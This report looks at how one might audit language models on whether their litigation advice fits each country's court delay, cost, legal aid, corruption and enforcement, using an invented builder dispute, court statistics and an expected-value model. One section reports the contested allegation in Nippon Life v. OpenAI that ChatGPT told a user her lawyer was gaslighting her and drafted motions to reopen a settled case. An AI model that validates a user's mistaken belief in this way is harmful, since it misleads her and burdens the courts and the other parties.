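# Testing whether language models fit litigation advice to national court conditions

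## What does it mean for legal advice to fit a country's courts?

Litigation advice covers whether and when to take a dispute to court, and what to try first or instead. Lawyers, advice charities and consumer bodies have long given it, and people now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT for it. Giving it well requires knowing both the law and how the courts work in practice. Countries with similar laws can have very different courts, so the same dispute can be worth a lawsuit in one country and not in another.

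The example throughout is an invented dispute. A customer hires a builder to redo her bathroom and pays a deposit equal to two months of her wages. The builder never starts the work and stops answering her calls. She describes this to a chatbot and asks whether she should sue.

Suppose the chatbot replies that the builder has broken the contract, that the customer has a right to her money back, and that she should demand it in writing and file a claim if he has not paid within 14 days. As a summary of contract law, that would be right or nearly right in many countries. The advice is fine if the local court decides claims of this size in four months, charges a day's pay to file, and sends an officer to collect from the builder's bank account if he loses. But suppose that, under the same law, cases take five years, she cannot recover what she spends on a lawyer, a clerk expects a bribe before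 he moves a file, and local builders ignore judgments without consequence. The reply would still be correct about the law, but following it could lead her to spend as much again as her deposit trying to get it back.

### Law and court conditions

"Court conditions" are the ways courts work in practice, as distinct from what the law says. These conditions differ between the two towns, and five matter most for the builder dispute.

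Delay is the time between filing a claim and getting a decision. Statisticians often estimate it as disposition time, which is the number of pending cases divided by the number the court resolves in a year, times 365. A court with 5,000 pending cases that resolves 4,000 a year has a disposition time of about 456 days. Because that figure covers the court's whole workload, it is only a rough guide to how long one customer's claim against a builder would take.

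Cost includes court fees, lawyers' fees, experts' reports and days off work. It also depends on fee shifting, a rule that the losing side pays some or all of the winner's legal costs. Fee shifting makes a strong claim cheaper to bring and a weak one riskier.

Legal aid is free or subsidised legal help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. A person can qualify for it and still find no one who provides it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in parts of England and Wales after a 2012 Act cut the scope of civil legal aid. Many offices stopped doing the work, which left "advice deserts" with no legally aided help.

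Corruption means that a judge or court official takes money or favours, or yields to pressure, in handling a case. It can decide who wins, and also whether a clerk loses a file or finds it again.

A customer who wins a judgment against a builder may still have to enforce it. If he ignores the order to pay, she gets no money until someone seizes his wages, bank balance or van. Whether she collects depends partly on the country's enforcement officers and partly on whether the builder has anything to seize.

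Law and court conditions overlap somewhat, because legislators write the rules on court fees, fee shifting and who qualifies for legal aid. The useful distinction is between rules that settle who is in the right and everything that determines what it takes to prove it and collect. A chatbot's answer can be entirely correct about whether the builder owes the money and still leave out what it would take to prove the claim and collect.

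Advice fits a country's courts when the action it recommends makes sense under the conditions the user would face there. The obvious failure is to ignore those conditions, but a chatbot can also overcorrect by steering the customer away from a cheap and quick local court because her country has a bad reputation.

### Language models, prompts and audits

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in the very large body of writing its developers trained it on. A prompt is the text a user gives it. Nippon Life (2026), an American insurer that is suing OpenAI, says in its complaint that the model analyses the prompt for patterns and context, then predicts the most appropriate sequence of words. The two sides disagree about a great deal, but OpenAI gives almost the same description in its defence, which Kalish (2026)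 quotes at length in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

On this description, the chatbot answers the customer with the missing builder from what it learned about courts in training and what she has typed, unless it also searches the web. Nippon Life's complaint adds that ChatGPT takes account of earlier messages in the same chat. If she mentioned earlier that she lives in Lisbon, she has in effect already named her jurisdiction, the country or region whose law and courts apply to her dispute. Without any mention of a place, the chatbot has to assume one or ask.

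An audit is a planned test in which researchers send controlled prompts to a model and measure patterns in its answers. Matched prompts suit this question. The tester keeps the builder, the deposit and the unanswered calls identical, changes only the country, and compares the recommended route, which is the main action each answer advises. The route may be to sue, negotiate, mediate, complain to a regulator or an ombudsman (an official who handles complaints outside court), or drop the matter. A difference between the answers does not by itself show that the model took account of the courts, because changing the country also changes the law.

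### Who asks, and who acts on the answer

Poor fit matters mainly if people ask chatbots such questions and act on the answers. The best figures on how many people ask come from the United Kingdom, where the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. The share was 26% among those aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, according to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their Legal Needs* (2026). The researchers recruited respondents through Prolific, an online panel, and people who take paid online surveys may well be more willing than most to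 try a chatbot.

People often asked practical questions about courts. The Law Gazette lists requests for help with a disputed parking fine and questions about what happens at a hearing and how to address the magistrates. According to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, only 6% used a chatbot and nothing else, so most also had a lawyer, an adviser or a website that might correct a bad answer.

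Evidence from outside Britain and the United States is less direct. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) covers a poll of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, in which nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. This suggests that young people in these countries are willing to confide in chatbots. However, the article gives no figure for legal disputes, and the finding may not apply to countries with the slowest or most corrupt courts.

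Owens and colleagues studied what people do with the answers by collecting 10,289 candidate Reddit posts, dated January 2023 to January 2026, from three legal forums and three forums about AI tools. After an automated screen, two team members read the remaining posts and kept the 153 that were first-person accounts of using a language model on the writer's own legal problem. A third of these concerned debt, consumer or money disputes, which would include the builder's. ChatGPT appeared in 90% of the accounts. In 77%, the writer had used AI to draft a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing, and in 33%, to help with strategy or negotiation, which includes questions like "should I sue?"

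Only 17.3% of the accounts mention any independent check of the model's output, whether against another model, a legal source or a professional. In about 30 threads, some of which overlap with this group, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was still time to change course. Owens and colleagues treat 17.3% as a lower bound because people may check without saying so.

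The kind of checking matters as much as the amount. Fifteen of the accounts describe putting the same question to several models and comparing the replies. This can expose an invented case citation, but it seems much less likely to expose a wrong assumption about courts, because models trained on similar writing may share it. Looking up the statute would not help the builder's customer either, because it would only confirm that he owes her the money, and the advice was already sound on that point.

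Among the Reddit accounts that report a clear result, favourable ones outnumber bad ones by about 20 to 1, but people who post about their lawsuits are probably not typical, and nobody verified the outcomes. In one account, a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a lawyer-like letter that a model had drafted. Such a letter presumably works because the recipient thinks a lawsuit might follow, and how seriously they take that threat depends on the local courts.

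A randomised trial gives a better measure of how readily people act on a chatbot's advice, though it did not cover legal questions. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK residents in July 2025. Each chose a topic from health, careers and relationships, answered some questions about it, and then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the model discussed the person's problem, and these versions varied in three ways: how much the model was told to emphasise safety, whether its advice was to be concrete or general, and whether it had access to the person's details. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about hobbies.

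Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The control figure suggests that many people will try, or say they tried, almost anything a chatbot proposes. Access to personal details raised the rate a little, from 73.6% to 77.7%. More worrying for legal advice, the rate stayed above 60% even where automated graders judged the stakes to be high, and the researchers found no sign that people followed high-stakes advice less.

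The trial is decent evidence that advice from a chatbot influences what people do, but it gives only weak evidence of how many would go to court because of it. People reported on their own behaviour, and the follow-up came after three weeks, enough time for the customer to send the builder a letter but hardly enough to finish a case. Suing also takes money and effort at every step, which gives people many chances to stop. The trial used the GPT-4o version of 13 May 2024, which was more than a year old at the time and nearly two and a half years old by October 2026.

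### The insurer's claim against OpenAI

One case now before an American court concerns someone who allegedly did. Nippon Life, an insurer, sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois on 4 March 2026. The following account is the insurer's, and OpenAI contests the claims.

Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024. She released the company from all claims connected with her policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning that she could not bring it again. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen it, and he replied that she could not. She then allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the insurer, the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted. The judge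 denied it 22 days later, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By the insurer's count, she then filed 21 more motions in that case. She also began a second lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon Life, and one of her filings there cited a court decision that does not exist.

Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI* reports that the insurer wants US$300,000 in compensation and US$10 million in punitive damages, and that OpenAI says the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever". In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to end the suit. According to Law360's summary in *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argued that the insurer should direct its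 complaint at the people who misuse ChatGPT. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026.

If the allegations are true, they show that a chatbot's answers can help put a person in court at real expense to both sides. They do not show that the advice failed to fit the courts, because the alleged mistake was about the law. Dela Torre had signed away her claim, and a cheaper or faster court would not have revived it. It is also unclear how much ChatGPT changed her mind. According to the insurer's own dates, she had written to her lawyer about reopening the settlement four days before she began asking ChatGPT for legal help.

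## How much do backlog, cost, legal aid and corruption differ between countries?

To judge whether a chatbot's advice fits the courts the builder's customer would face, a tester needs facts about those courts. This report uses five places as test cases from here on: the United States, England and Wales, Italy, India and Nigeria. They are far apart on a widely used ranking from the World Justice Project (WJP), an American research organisation that surveys lawyers and the public around the world. In its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025), the United Kingdom came 14th of 143 countries and jurisdictions, the United States 27th, Italy 34th, India 86th and Nigeria 120th.

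A country's overall rank is too coarse to settle whether someone should sue over two months' wages. That decision requires separate figures for delay, cost, legal aid and corruption, which are not equally available for every country. There are good data on delay for England and Wales and for Italy. For the United States, the most reliable comparison with other countries is of whether people can afford to use the courts. The World Justice Project's surveys are useful partly because they cover all five places on the same basis, whereas the European court statistics don't cover India or Nigeria.

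### How long a case takes

The figure closest to the customer's question comes from England and Wales, where the Ministry of Justice measures the time from the start of a small claim to its trial. For claims that reached trial in April to June 2026, the median was 41 weeks, according to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026). The mean was higher, at 48.5 weeks, because a minority of very slow cases raised it. The median for all of 2025 was 39.3 weeks, nearly four weeks less than in 2024, according to Legal Futures' *“We’re making progress” says minister as county court delays fall*.

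The customer would wait that long only if her case went to trial, and few cases do. In the same quarter of 2026, the county courts received 571,000 claims, defendants contested 82,000, and judges held 12,000 trials, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* (2026). Most of the cases tried that spring began the year before, so these figures cover different groups of cases, but there were still far fewer trials than claims. About 94% of the judgments were default judgments, which courts enter when the defendant has not responded.

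In the invented dispute, a builder who ignores phone calls may well ignore a court claim too. The customer could then win without a trial, and her main difficulty would be collecting the money. If a chatbot told her to expect a ten-month wait, that would be roughly right for a contested claim, but it could discourage her from bringing a claim that the builder would not have contested.

Comparisons between European countries mostly use estimates calculated from court totals. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, collects these totals from governments. It publishes both disposition time (pending cases divided by cases resolved in a year, times 365) and the clearance rate (cases resolved in a year divided by new cases, as a percentage).

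Disposition time is the number of days a court would need to resolve all its pending cases if it received no new ones and kept working at the same pace. The Council of Europe calls it the "theoretical time necessary to process a case". The clearance rate is the number of cases resolved as a percentage of cases received, so the backlog shrinks when the rate is above 100% and grows when it is below.

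In 2024, Italy's courts of first instance, where cases start, received 2.33 new contested civil and commercial cases per 100 inhabitants. For these cases, the clearance rate was 95.0% and the disposition time was 584 days (CEPEJ, 2025). These three figures are enough to calculate the size of the backlog.

1. Cases resolved: 0.95 × 2.33 ≈ 2.21 per 100 inhabitants.
2. Cases pending at the end of the year: (584 ÷ 365) × 2.21 ≈ 3.54 per 100 inhabitants.
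3. Cases added to the backlog during the year: 2.33 − 2.21 ≈ 0.12 per 100 inhabitants.

Italian courts therefore ended 2024 with about 1.6 years of pending work. If they kept receiving and resolving cases at the 2024 rates, disposition time would lengthen by about 19 days every year (365 × (1 ÷ 0.95 − 1)).

A clearance rate can fall below 100% because new cases rise, even if judges don't slow down. In Italy, new cases rose from 2.15 per 100 inhabitants in 2023 to 2.33 in 2024. Had they stayed at 2.15, the 2.21 cases per 100 inhabitants that courts resolved in 2024 would have given a clearance rate of about 103%, and the backlog would have shrunk.

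The median first-instance disposition time across the European Union was 248 days, so Italy's was more than twice as long. The gap was wider on appeal, where Italy's figure was 691 days for courts of second instance and 941 for its supreme court, against EU medians of 207 and 205. The Council of Europe observes that the highest courts are generally the most efficient, but Italy's is slower than its lower courts. A builder who can appeal could therefore more than double the customer's wait, which gives him a bargaining advantage even if he expects to lose.

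Italy's civil courts are also getting faster. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice and the National Recovery and Resilience Plan* (2026) reports an estimate by Istat, the national statistics office, of how long a civil case takes to pass through all three levels of court. The estimate fell from 2,512 days in 2019 to 1,789 at the end of 2025. The drop of almost two years, or 28.8%, is short of the 40% Italy promised under its EU-backed recovery plan. A model that learned about Italian courts mainly from older writing could easily be wrong by almost two years.

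Italy's 584 days and the English 41 weeks (287 days) measure different things, so they do not show that Italian courts take twice as long. The English figure is the observed time for small claims that went to trial. The Italian figure is based on the ratio of pending to resolved cases, and it covers all contested civil and commercial cases, including ones much larger than a dispute over a bathroom. Italy's distance from the EU median is good evidence that its courts are slow by European standards, but it cannot be used to predict when the customer in Bologna will get her judgment.

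In the United States, state and local courts handle small claims, and their speed and fees vary. Oklahoma Watch's *Long Story Short* (2026) describes a tenant who was in court seven days after his landlord filed to evict him. Filing such a case in Oklahoma or Tulsa county costs as little as $58, and the state's eviction timetable is among the fastest in the country. A court can therefore be fast and cheap for the person who files while leaving the other side hardly any time to find help. Eviction has its own procedure, so these figures don't apply to a claim for a deposit.

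### What it costs, and who gets help

Court fees can be a substantial share of a small claim. In *The Vanishing Court*, the barrister Jacob Meagher describes his own claim in England over a large television that produced neither picture nor sound. He paid £455 to start the claim online and a further £346 for the trial, a total of £801 before any lawyers' fees. The retailer complained that court fees came to a quarter of the television's price. The trial was to last 90 minutes, but both sides had to keep the whole day free because the court would not fix a time. Keeping a day free would cost the builder's customer another day's pay.

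Lawyers cost far more than court fees. According to Meagher, the top guideline hourly rate for solicitors reached £579 plus tax in 2026. A dispute over a bathroom wouldn't justify that rate, but even at a third of it, four hours of work would cost about as much as Meagher's two court fees. In at least 59% of civil cases in the county court from July to September 2025, at least one party had no lawyer.

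The £801 in fees comes from one case, Meagher's, and depends on the size of that claim, so it is not a national average. It is most useful for checking vague answers. A chatbot that tells an English customer that small claims are "low-cost", without mentioning the separate fees for the claim and the trial, omits information she needs before she starts.

Legal aid may not fill the gap. England and Wales has advice deserts, and Meagher says even the poorest people are increasingly unlikely to get civil legal aid. In the United States, low-income people received inadequate or no help for 92% of the civil legal problems they reported, according to Berkeley's Civil Justice Research Initiative. In the past year, 74% of low-income households had had at least one such problem.

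The 92% figure covers every kind of civil problem and combines people who got some help with people who got none, so it does not show how likely a consumer whose builder has disappeared is to get help. It also does not show who qualifies for legal aid. To check the sentence "you may be eligible for legal aid", a tester has to look up each country's income limit and whether its scheme covers disputes with traders.

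### What the World Justice Project index measures

Civil justice is one of the eight factors in the WJP index, and most of its seven sub-factors correspond closely to the court conditions in the builder dispute. The first covers whether people can access and afford the courts, including whether they know their remedies, can pay for advice, and face unreasonable fees or procedural hurdles. The next two cover unreasonable delay and whether winners can enforce their judgments promptly. Two more cover pressure on the court, one from bribery and improper influence by private interests and the other from government interference. The remaining two cover discrimination and the quality of alternatives to court, such as mediation.

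The scores come from questionnaires. Every year the WJP surveys legal practitioners and academics, who answer in one of four fields: civil and commercial law, criminal justice, labour law and public health. Every few years it also hires local polling companies to survey the general public in each country. It converts the answers to numbers, rescales them from 0 to 1, and takes simple averages to get sub-factor scores and then factor scores. It also compares the results with more than 90 outside sources. The 2025 edition used answers from over 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 experts.

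Simple averaging can hide a severe weakness. For example, a hypothetical country might score 0.70 on six of the seven civil justice sub-factors and 0.40 on the other, access and affordability. Its civil justice score would be (6 × 0.70 + 0.40) ÷ 7, or about 0.66, which looks respectable. Because civil justice is only one of eight factors, the weakness has even less effect on the overall score.

The United States also ranks much lower on access and affordability than it does overall. In 2025 it ranked 27th overall and 37th for civil justice (World Justice Project, 2025), but 112th of 143 countries on access and affordability, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). That was five places lower than in 2024 and more than 40 lower than in 2015, though some of the longer fall may reflect countries that have joined the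 index since. The student newspaper USM Free Press (2025) reports that the United States came last among both the 31 countries in its region and the 51 high-income countries, which include Russia, Panama and Kuwait. The World Justice Project (2023) had already described long-term weaknesses in American civil justice that set the country apart from most other rich ones.

A chatbot that assumes American courts without saying so may give people elsewhere advice that is too optimistic about corruption or enforcement and too pessimistic about cost. Advice based on American lawyers' bills might discourage a customer whose own courts are more affordable, and 111 countries did better than the United States on the WJP's measure in 2025.

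The WJP published its 2026 results on 21 October. ABC Color's *Estados Unidos cae hasta el puesto 30 de 143* (2026) reports that the United States fell three places to 30th overall and ten places to 47th on civil justice. La Opinión's *Índice mundial alerta sobre retroceso del Estado de derecho* (2026) gives its overall score as 0.67. Neither article gives its new rank on access and affordability, so the earlier rank of 112th remains the figure to cite until someone checks the WJP's tables. India fell two places to 88th, with a score of 0.48, according to The Indian Express' *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026).

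The ten-place fall may not mean that American courts now offer an ordinary litigant much less. Curierul Național's *România se clasează pe locul 45 din 143* (2026) reports that civil justice scores fell in 64% of countries in 2026, and that improper government influence was a central reason. Access and affordability improved in 54% of countries. Government pressure on judges is serious, but it rarely affects a dispute about a bathroom. If it lowered the American score, the customer's prospects in an American small claims court may have barely changed.

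The index's "absence of corruption" factor, on which the United States ranked 24th in 2025 and 27th in 2026, is a poor guide to corruption in courts because it also covers the executive, the police and military, and the legislature. Two sub-factors are more relevant. One measures bribery and private influence in civil justice. The other measures whether judges and court officials take bribes to do their duties or speed things up, which covers the clerk who wants money before he moves a file. Both are composite scores, so the customer can't use them to work out how likely a clerk is to ask her for money, or how much. For that, a tester would want a survey that asks people who dealt with a court whether anyone there demanded a bribe.

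The table gives the main figures for the five places. A dash means the figure is missing here, and a tester would need to get it from national records or surveys before grading an answer on that point.

| Place | Delay | Cost and legal help | WJP overall rank and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | No single national figure; seven days from filing to court in one Oklahoma eviction | 112th of 143 on access and affordability (2025); no or inadequate help for 92% of low-income people's civil problems | 27th, 0.68 (2025); 30th, 0.67 (2026) |
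| England and Wales | Median of 41 weeks from claim to trial for small claims (April–June 2026) | £801 in court fees in one consumer claim; solicitors' guideline rates up to £579 an hour (2026) | 14th, 0.78 (2025, whole United Kingdom) |
| Italy | Disposition time of 584 days for contested civil and commercial cases at first instance (2024) | – | 34th, 0.66 (2025) |
| India | – | – | 86th, 0.49 (2025); 88th, 0.48 (2026) |
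| Nigeria | – | – | 120th, 0.41 (2025) |

### How far to trust the figures

The WJP's figures and the courts' own records have nearly opposite weaknesses. The WJP measures how people experience and perceive the courts, and several of its definitions depend on the word "unreasonable". Lawyers used to four-year cases may consider two years quick, while lawyers used to six-month cases would consider it unreasonable. Some of the differences between countries could therefore reflect different expectations. Court records avoid this problem, but they include only people who went to court. If fees or delays put most customers off suing builders, the remaining cases could move quickly, and the statistics would look good because so few people had sued. A household survey can also reach the people who gave up.

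Court records also count a case as resolved without showing whether anyone got what they were owed. Nearly half of the evictions that landlords filed in Oklahoma County in the first quarter of 2026 ended in dismissal, according to a local charity's data cited by Oklahoma Watch. Dismissals often follow payment, so the landlord may have been satisfied, but in other kinds of case a dismissal can mean that the claimant ran out of money or patience. Disposition time is calculated the same way for all of these endings. The endings also don't show whether a winner managed to collect, which could be the hardest part for the builder's customer.

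Two sources can agree because they share data. The European Commission's *EU Justice Scoreboard*, which compares courts across the member states, takes much of its data from CEPEJ, which gets them from the governments. A chatbot's statement about Italian delay that matches both has therefore been checked against only one set of numbers.

Conditions in a local court can also differ greatly from the national average. In Milan, disposition time was 418 days in 2024, almost the same as in 2019 and below the Italian average. In L'Aquila, a much smaller court, it had risen by 111%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Civil justice*. The president of the L'Aquila court blamed a surge in two types of case and a shortage of judges, with eight of 14 planned posts filled. Both courts apply the same national law, so the problem of fitting advice to court conditions also arises within a single country.

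Court waits also vary within England. Landlord Knowledge's *Eviction court wait times* reports that landlords seeking possession wait up to 16 weeks in London and Birmingham, and six to ten weeks in places like Blackpool, Leeds and Oxford. The data come from a firm that sells eviction services and cover only possession cases, so they are weak evidence about small claims. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Data Visualisation Tool* (2026) is a better source. It breaks official figures down by county court, so a tester can check an answer against figures for the customer's own town.

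Even good figures are often out of date. CEPEJ's 2025 study used data from 2024. Its next evaluation, with 2025 data, was due for adoption on 3 and 4 December 2026, according to CEPEJ (2026), so the data in the newest European comparison are usually at least a year old. The WJP publishes its index every year but does not repeat its household polls every year. The 2026 edition drew on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 expert ones, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Ranks 142nd in 2026 Rule of Law Index* (2026). The household total is the same round number as the year before, which suggests that the WJP reused many of those answers. If so, much of the change between the 2025 and 2026 editions reflects the views of the experts, whose number fell by about a sixth.

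Ranks also exaggerate small movements. In 2025, six countries, including India, had scores that round to 0.49, and eight more had scores that round to 0.50. A change too small for anyone in a courtroom to notice could therefore move India past several of them, so scores are more reliable than ranks for comparing countries. It is also safer to use the WJP's own tables than press reports. The Indian Express article, for example, puts Sweden fourth in its text but New Zealand fourth in its table.

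The gaps for India and Nigeria are the most serious limit, because these are the two places where an American or British assumption seems most likely to mislead. Overall ranks can't safely fill them, because a country's rank on one measure can be far from its overall rank. In 2025 the United States ranked 85 places better overall than it did on access and affordability. Nigeria's overall rank of 120th therefore doesn't establish that its courts are slow, expensive and corrupt, or that a good answer should steer the customer away from them. The WJP's country pages give scores for all 44 sub-factors, and those for delay, access, bribery and enforcement are a better starting point, though they still describe a whole country. A small claim in Lagos might go through a quicker or cheaper procedure than the national score suggests, and a tester would need local court rules and records to find out.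 A tester who marked a chatbot down for recommending court in Nigeria without that evidence would be relying on a stereotype.

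## When should court conditions change the advice?

Court conditions should change the advice if they change which option would leave the customer best off. Economists who study litigation usually start by comparing its expected gain with its cost. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, assumes that people sue when the expected gain is larger. Where each side pays its own costs, *The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* gives the expected benefit of a trial as the chance of winning times the amount claimed, minus the claimant's costs.

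That calculation has no place for a builder who ignores the judgment or a court that takes six years. The version below adds both, along with the risk of having to pay the other side:

V = p × e × A / (1 + r)^T − C − (1 − p) × K

- V is the value of suing, in today's money.
- p is the chance of winning.
- e is the share of the award that the customer manages to collect.
- A is the amount of the claim.
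- r is the yearly discount rate, which measures how much less she values money that arrives a year later.
- T is the number of years until she is paid.
- C is what she spends on the case, after any legal aid.
- K is what she owes the builder if she loses.

If V is above zero, suing is better than dropping the matter. If the builder has offered a settlement, V has to be higher than the offer.

### The same claim in two courts

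Suppose the deposit was 2,000, the customer has a 70% chance of winning, she discounts future money at 10% a year, and she would owe the builder nothing if she lost. These figures and those for the two courts are invented.

In a quick court, she collects 90% of what she wins, gets it after six months and spends 150. On average she collects 0.7 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,260. The wait reduces that to about 1,201 in today's money, and subtracting her costs leaves about 1,051.

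In a slow court, she collects half of what she wins, waits six years and spends 600. Her expected collection is 0.7 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 700, which is worth about 395 today. After costs, she is about 205 worse off than if she did not sue. Better evidence would not make suing worthwhile, because V would be about −36 even if she were certain to win. If legal aid cut her costs to 50, however, suing would be worth about 345.

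Now suppose the builder gets in touch and offers her 800, payable at once.

| Court | Value of suing | Best choice with no offer | Best choice with an offer of 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 1,051 | Sue | Sue, or ask for more |
| Slow, no legal aid | −205 | Do not take the case to trial | Accept |
| Slow, with legal aid | 345 | Sue | Accept |

If the quick court took six years but was otherwise unchanged, suing would still be worth about 561. It would be worth 517 if only the share she collects changed, and 601 if only her costs changed. Any one of these changes makes 800 the better option, but only a combination of them pushes V below zero. A chatbot that warns about the wait but leaves out cost and enforcement therefore misses much of the reason not to sue.

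Corruption lowers p if the builder can influence the judge. In the quick court, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.4 cuts the value of suing to about 536, and the offer of 800 becomes the better choice once p drops below about 0.55. Corruption can also lengthen T, if a clerk delays the file, or reduce e, if an officer warns the builder to empty his bank account. How far to lower p depends on whether this builder would pay a bribe over a claim of 2,000, and many would not.

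The example sets K at zero, but fee shifting can change the advice. If losing would cost her 1,000, suing in the quick court is worth about 751, so the offer is better. The formula also ignores that a winner may recover her own costs, a right that is worth less where judgments are hard to collect. If the losing builder in the slow court had to repay her 600, the repayment would be worth only about 119 today, and suing would still leave her 86 worse off.

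### How good are the inputs?

The chance of winning is the hardest number to estimate. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, built a statistical model to forecast whether American civil cases would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. They used 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022, and at each point gave the model only what was already on the court record. It was right 61% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing the most common result, a loss for the claimant. Forecasts that gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability were correct 95 to 97% of the time.

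A chatbot usually has much less information than a court record contains, because it has heard only the customer's side. People also tend to overrate their own cases. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) studied dismissed workers' claims for severance pay in Mexico City's labour court. In one group of cases, workers put their chance of winning at 79%, while a forecast based on similar past cases put it at 41%. Using these values for p in the invented quick court makes going to court worth 1,206 and 554 respectively. The chatbot will therefore tell the customer to reject the builder's 800 if it accepts her confidence, but to take it if it uses the forecast.

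The Mexican records also show that workers can have strong legal rights and still get poor results. The law entitled most dismissed workers to at least 90 days' wages and required the court to decide within three months. Cases that ended in a judgment took 2.4 years on average, even without counting those still open. More than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing. Private lawyers typically charged about 2,000 pesos (US$100) to file, plus 30% of anything the worker recovered. Workers lost money in around 40% of the cases these lawyers filed.

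A 10% discount rate may be too low for someone who needs the money. The median worker in the Mexican survey reported a rate of 50% a year. At that rate, the builder's customer would value the quick court at about 879, only a little above the offer, and the slow court with legal aid at about 11. Asking whether she can manage without the money for a year could improve a chatbot's advice more than looking up another court statistic.

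V is also only an average. If 90% of winners in the quick court collect in full and the rest get nothing, the customer has a 37% chance of collecting nothing and owing 150. Shavell notes that people who dislike risk find settlement more attractive for this reason, so a customer with no savings might sensibly take 800 over a gamble worth 1,051 on average.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

Most disputes end before trial, but what a court would do still affects how they end. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) is the classic account, and it concerns divorce. Each spouse knows roughly what a judge would order if talks failed, which gives each of them "bargaining chips". Delay and weak enforcement reduce the value of those chips. The paper points out that $100 today is better than a promise of $10 a year for ten years, partly because the other person may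 break the promise and enforcing it may be expensive. In *Divorce Bargaining*, Mnookin later argued that the legal system mainly affects the many couples who negotiate, rather than the few who fight in court.

Shavell shows how to find the settlements that both sides would prefer to a trial. The claimant would accept no less than her value of suing, and the defendant would pay no more than he expects to pay her if she sues, plus his own costs. Suppose the builder agrees with the customer about her chances, discounts at the same rate and would spend as much on the case as she would. In the quick court, he would pay up to 1,351 and she would accept no less than 1,051, so she should ask for more than the 800 offered. In the slow court, he would pay at most 995, so 800 is close to the best she could get.

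The builder might offer nothing, though, if he knows that a lawsuit would cost the customer more than it brought in. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe a husband who threatens to go to court unless his wife accepts $4,500 of their $10,000, when a trial would leave him with only $4,000. With good legal advice, she can normally call his bluff. The builder could likewise call the customer's bluff if she threatened to sue in the slow court. Legal aid makes her threat believable, because suing is then worth 345 to her. It may therefore be why he offers 800, even though it doesn't change whether she should accept.

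Filing also doesn't commit the customer to the whole case. *Civil Procedure*, a survey of the economics of court rules, subtracts only the cost of reaching the next stage when it values a claim. Suppose filing in the slow court costs 60 of the total 600, and she can withdraw later for free. If the builder might respond to the filing by paying 800, filing is worthwhile when the chance of that is above 7.5%. A chatbot could therefore be right to recommend filing in a court where going to trial would be a mistake.

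It is less clear how much this shadow affects ordinary people. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, leaves the question open but hypothesizes that the effect depends on how people frame their claims, how their lawyers are involved and whom they can ask for information. The customer may not know what the local court would do, while a builder sued by several customers probably knows very well. Telling the customer about court conditions could improve her position even if she never files.

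### What else the formula leaves out

Waiting can be risky for the customer even if V is low today, because most legal systems set a limitation period, after which a court will reject a claim however strong it is. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in areas such as the courts, distinguishes the legal date of a submission from the date of a decision. Filing on time secures the legal date even if the decision comes years later. If a chatbot suggests negotiating for a few months without mentioning the deadline, the customer could lose her claim, leaving the builder no reason to keep negotiating.

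The formula also does not work for urgent orders. A tenant whose landlord has changed the locks wants to get back in tonight, and money in six years is a poor substitute. Courts that are slow to hold trials may still hear emergency applications quickly. The builder's customer might also need an urgent order if the builder were about to sell his van and leave the country. In both cases, a chatbot that advised against court because of the average wait would be using the wrong figure.

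People can also put pressure on each other outside court. Mnookin and Kornhauser describe a mother who makes visits harder when the father stops paying child support. The law does not allow this, but it may be faster, cheaper and more effective than going back to a judge. Fear of retaliation can also deter a claim. An employee may fear losing her job, a tenant may fear losing her lease, and a customer may fear a builder who knows where she lives. These risks vary more between relationships than between countries, so the chatbot would have to ask about them.

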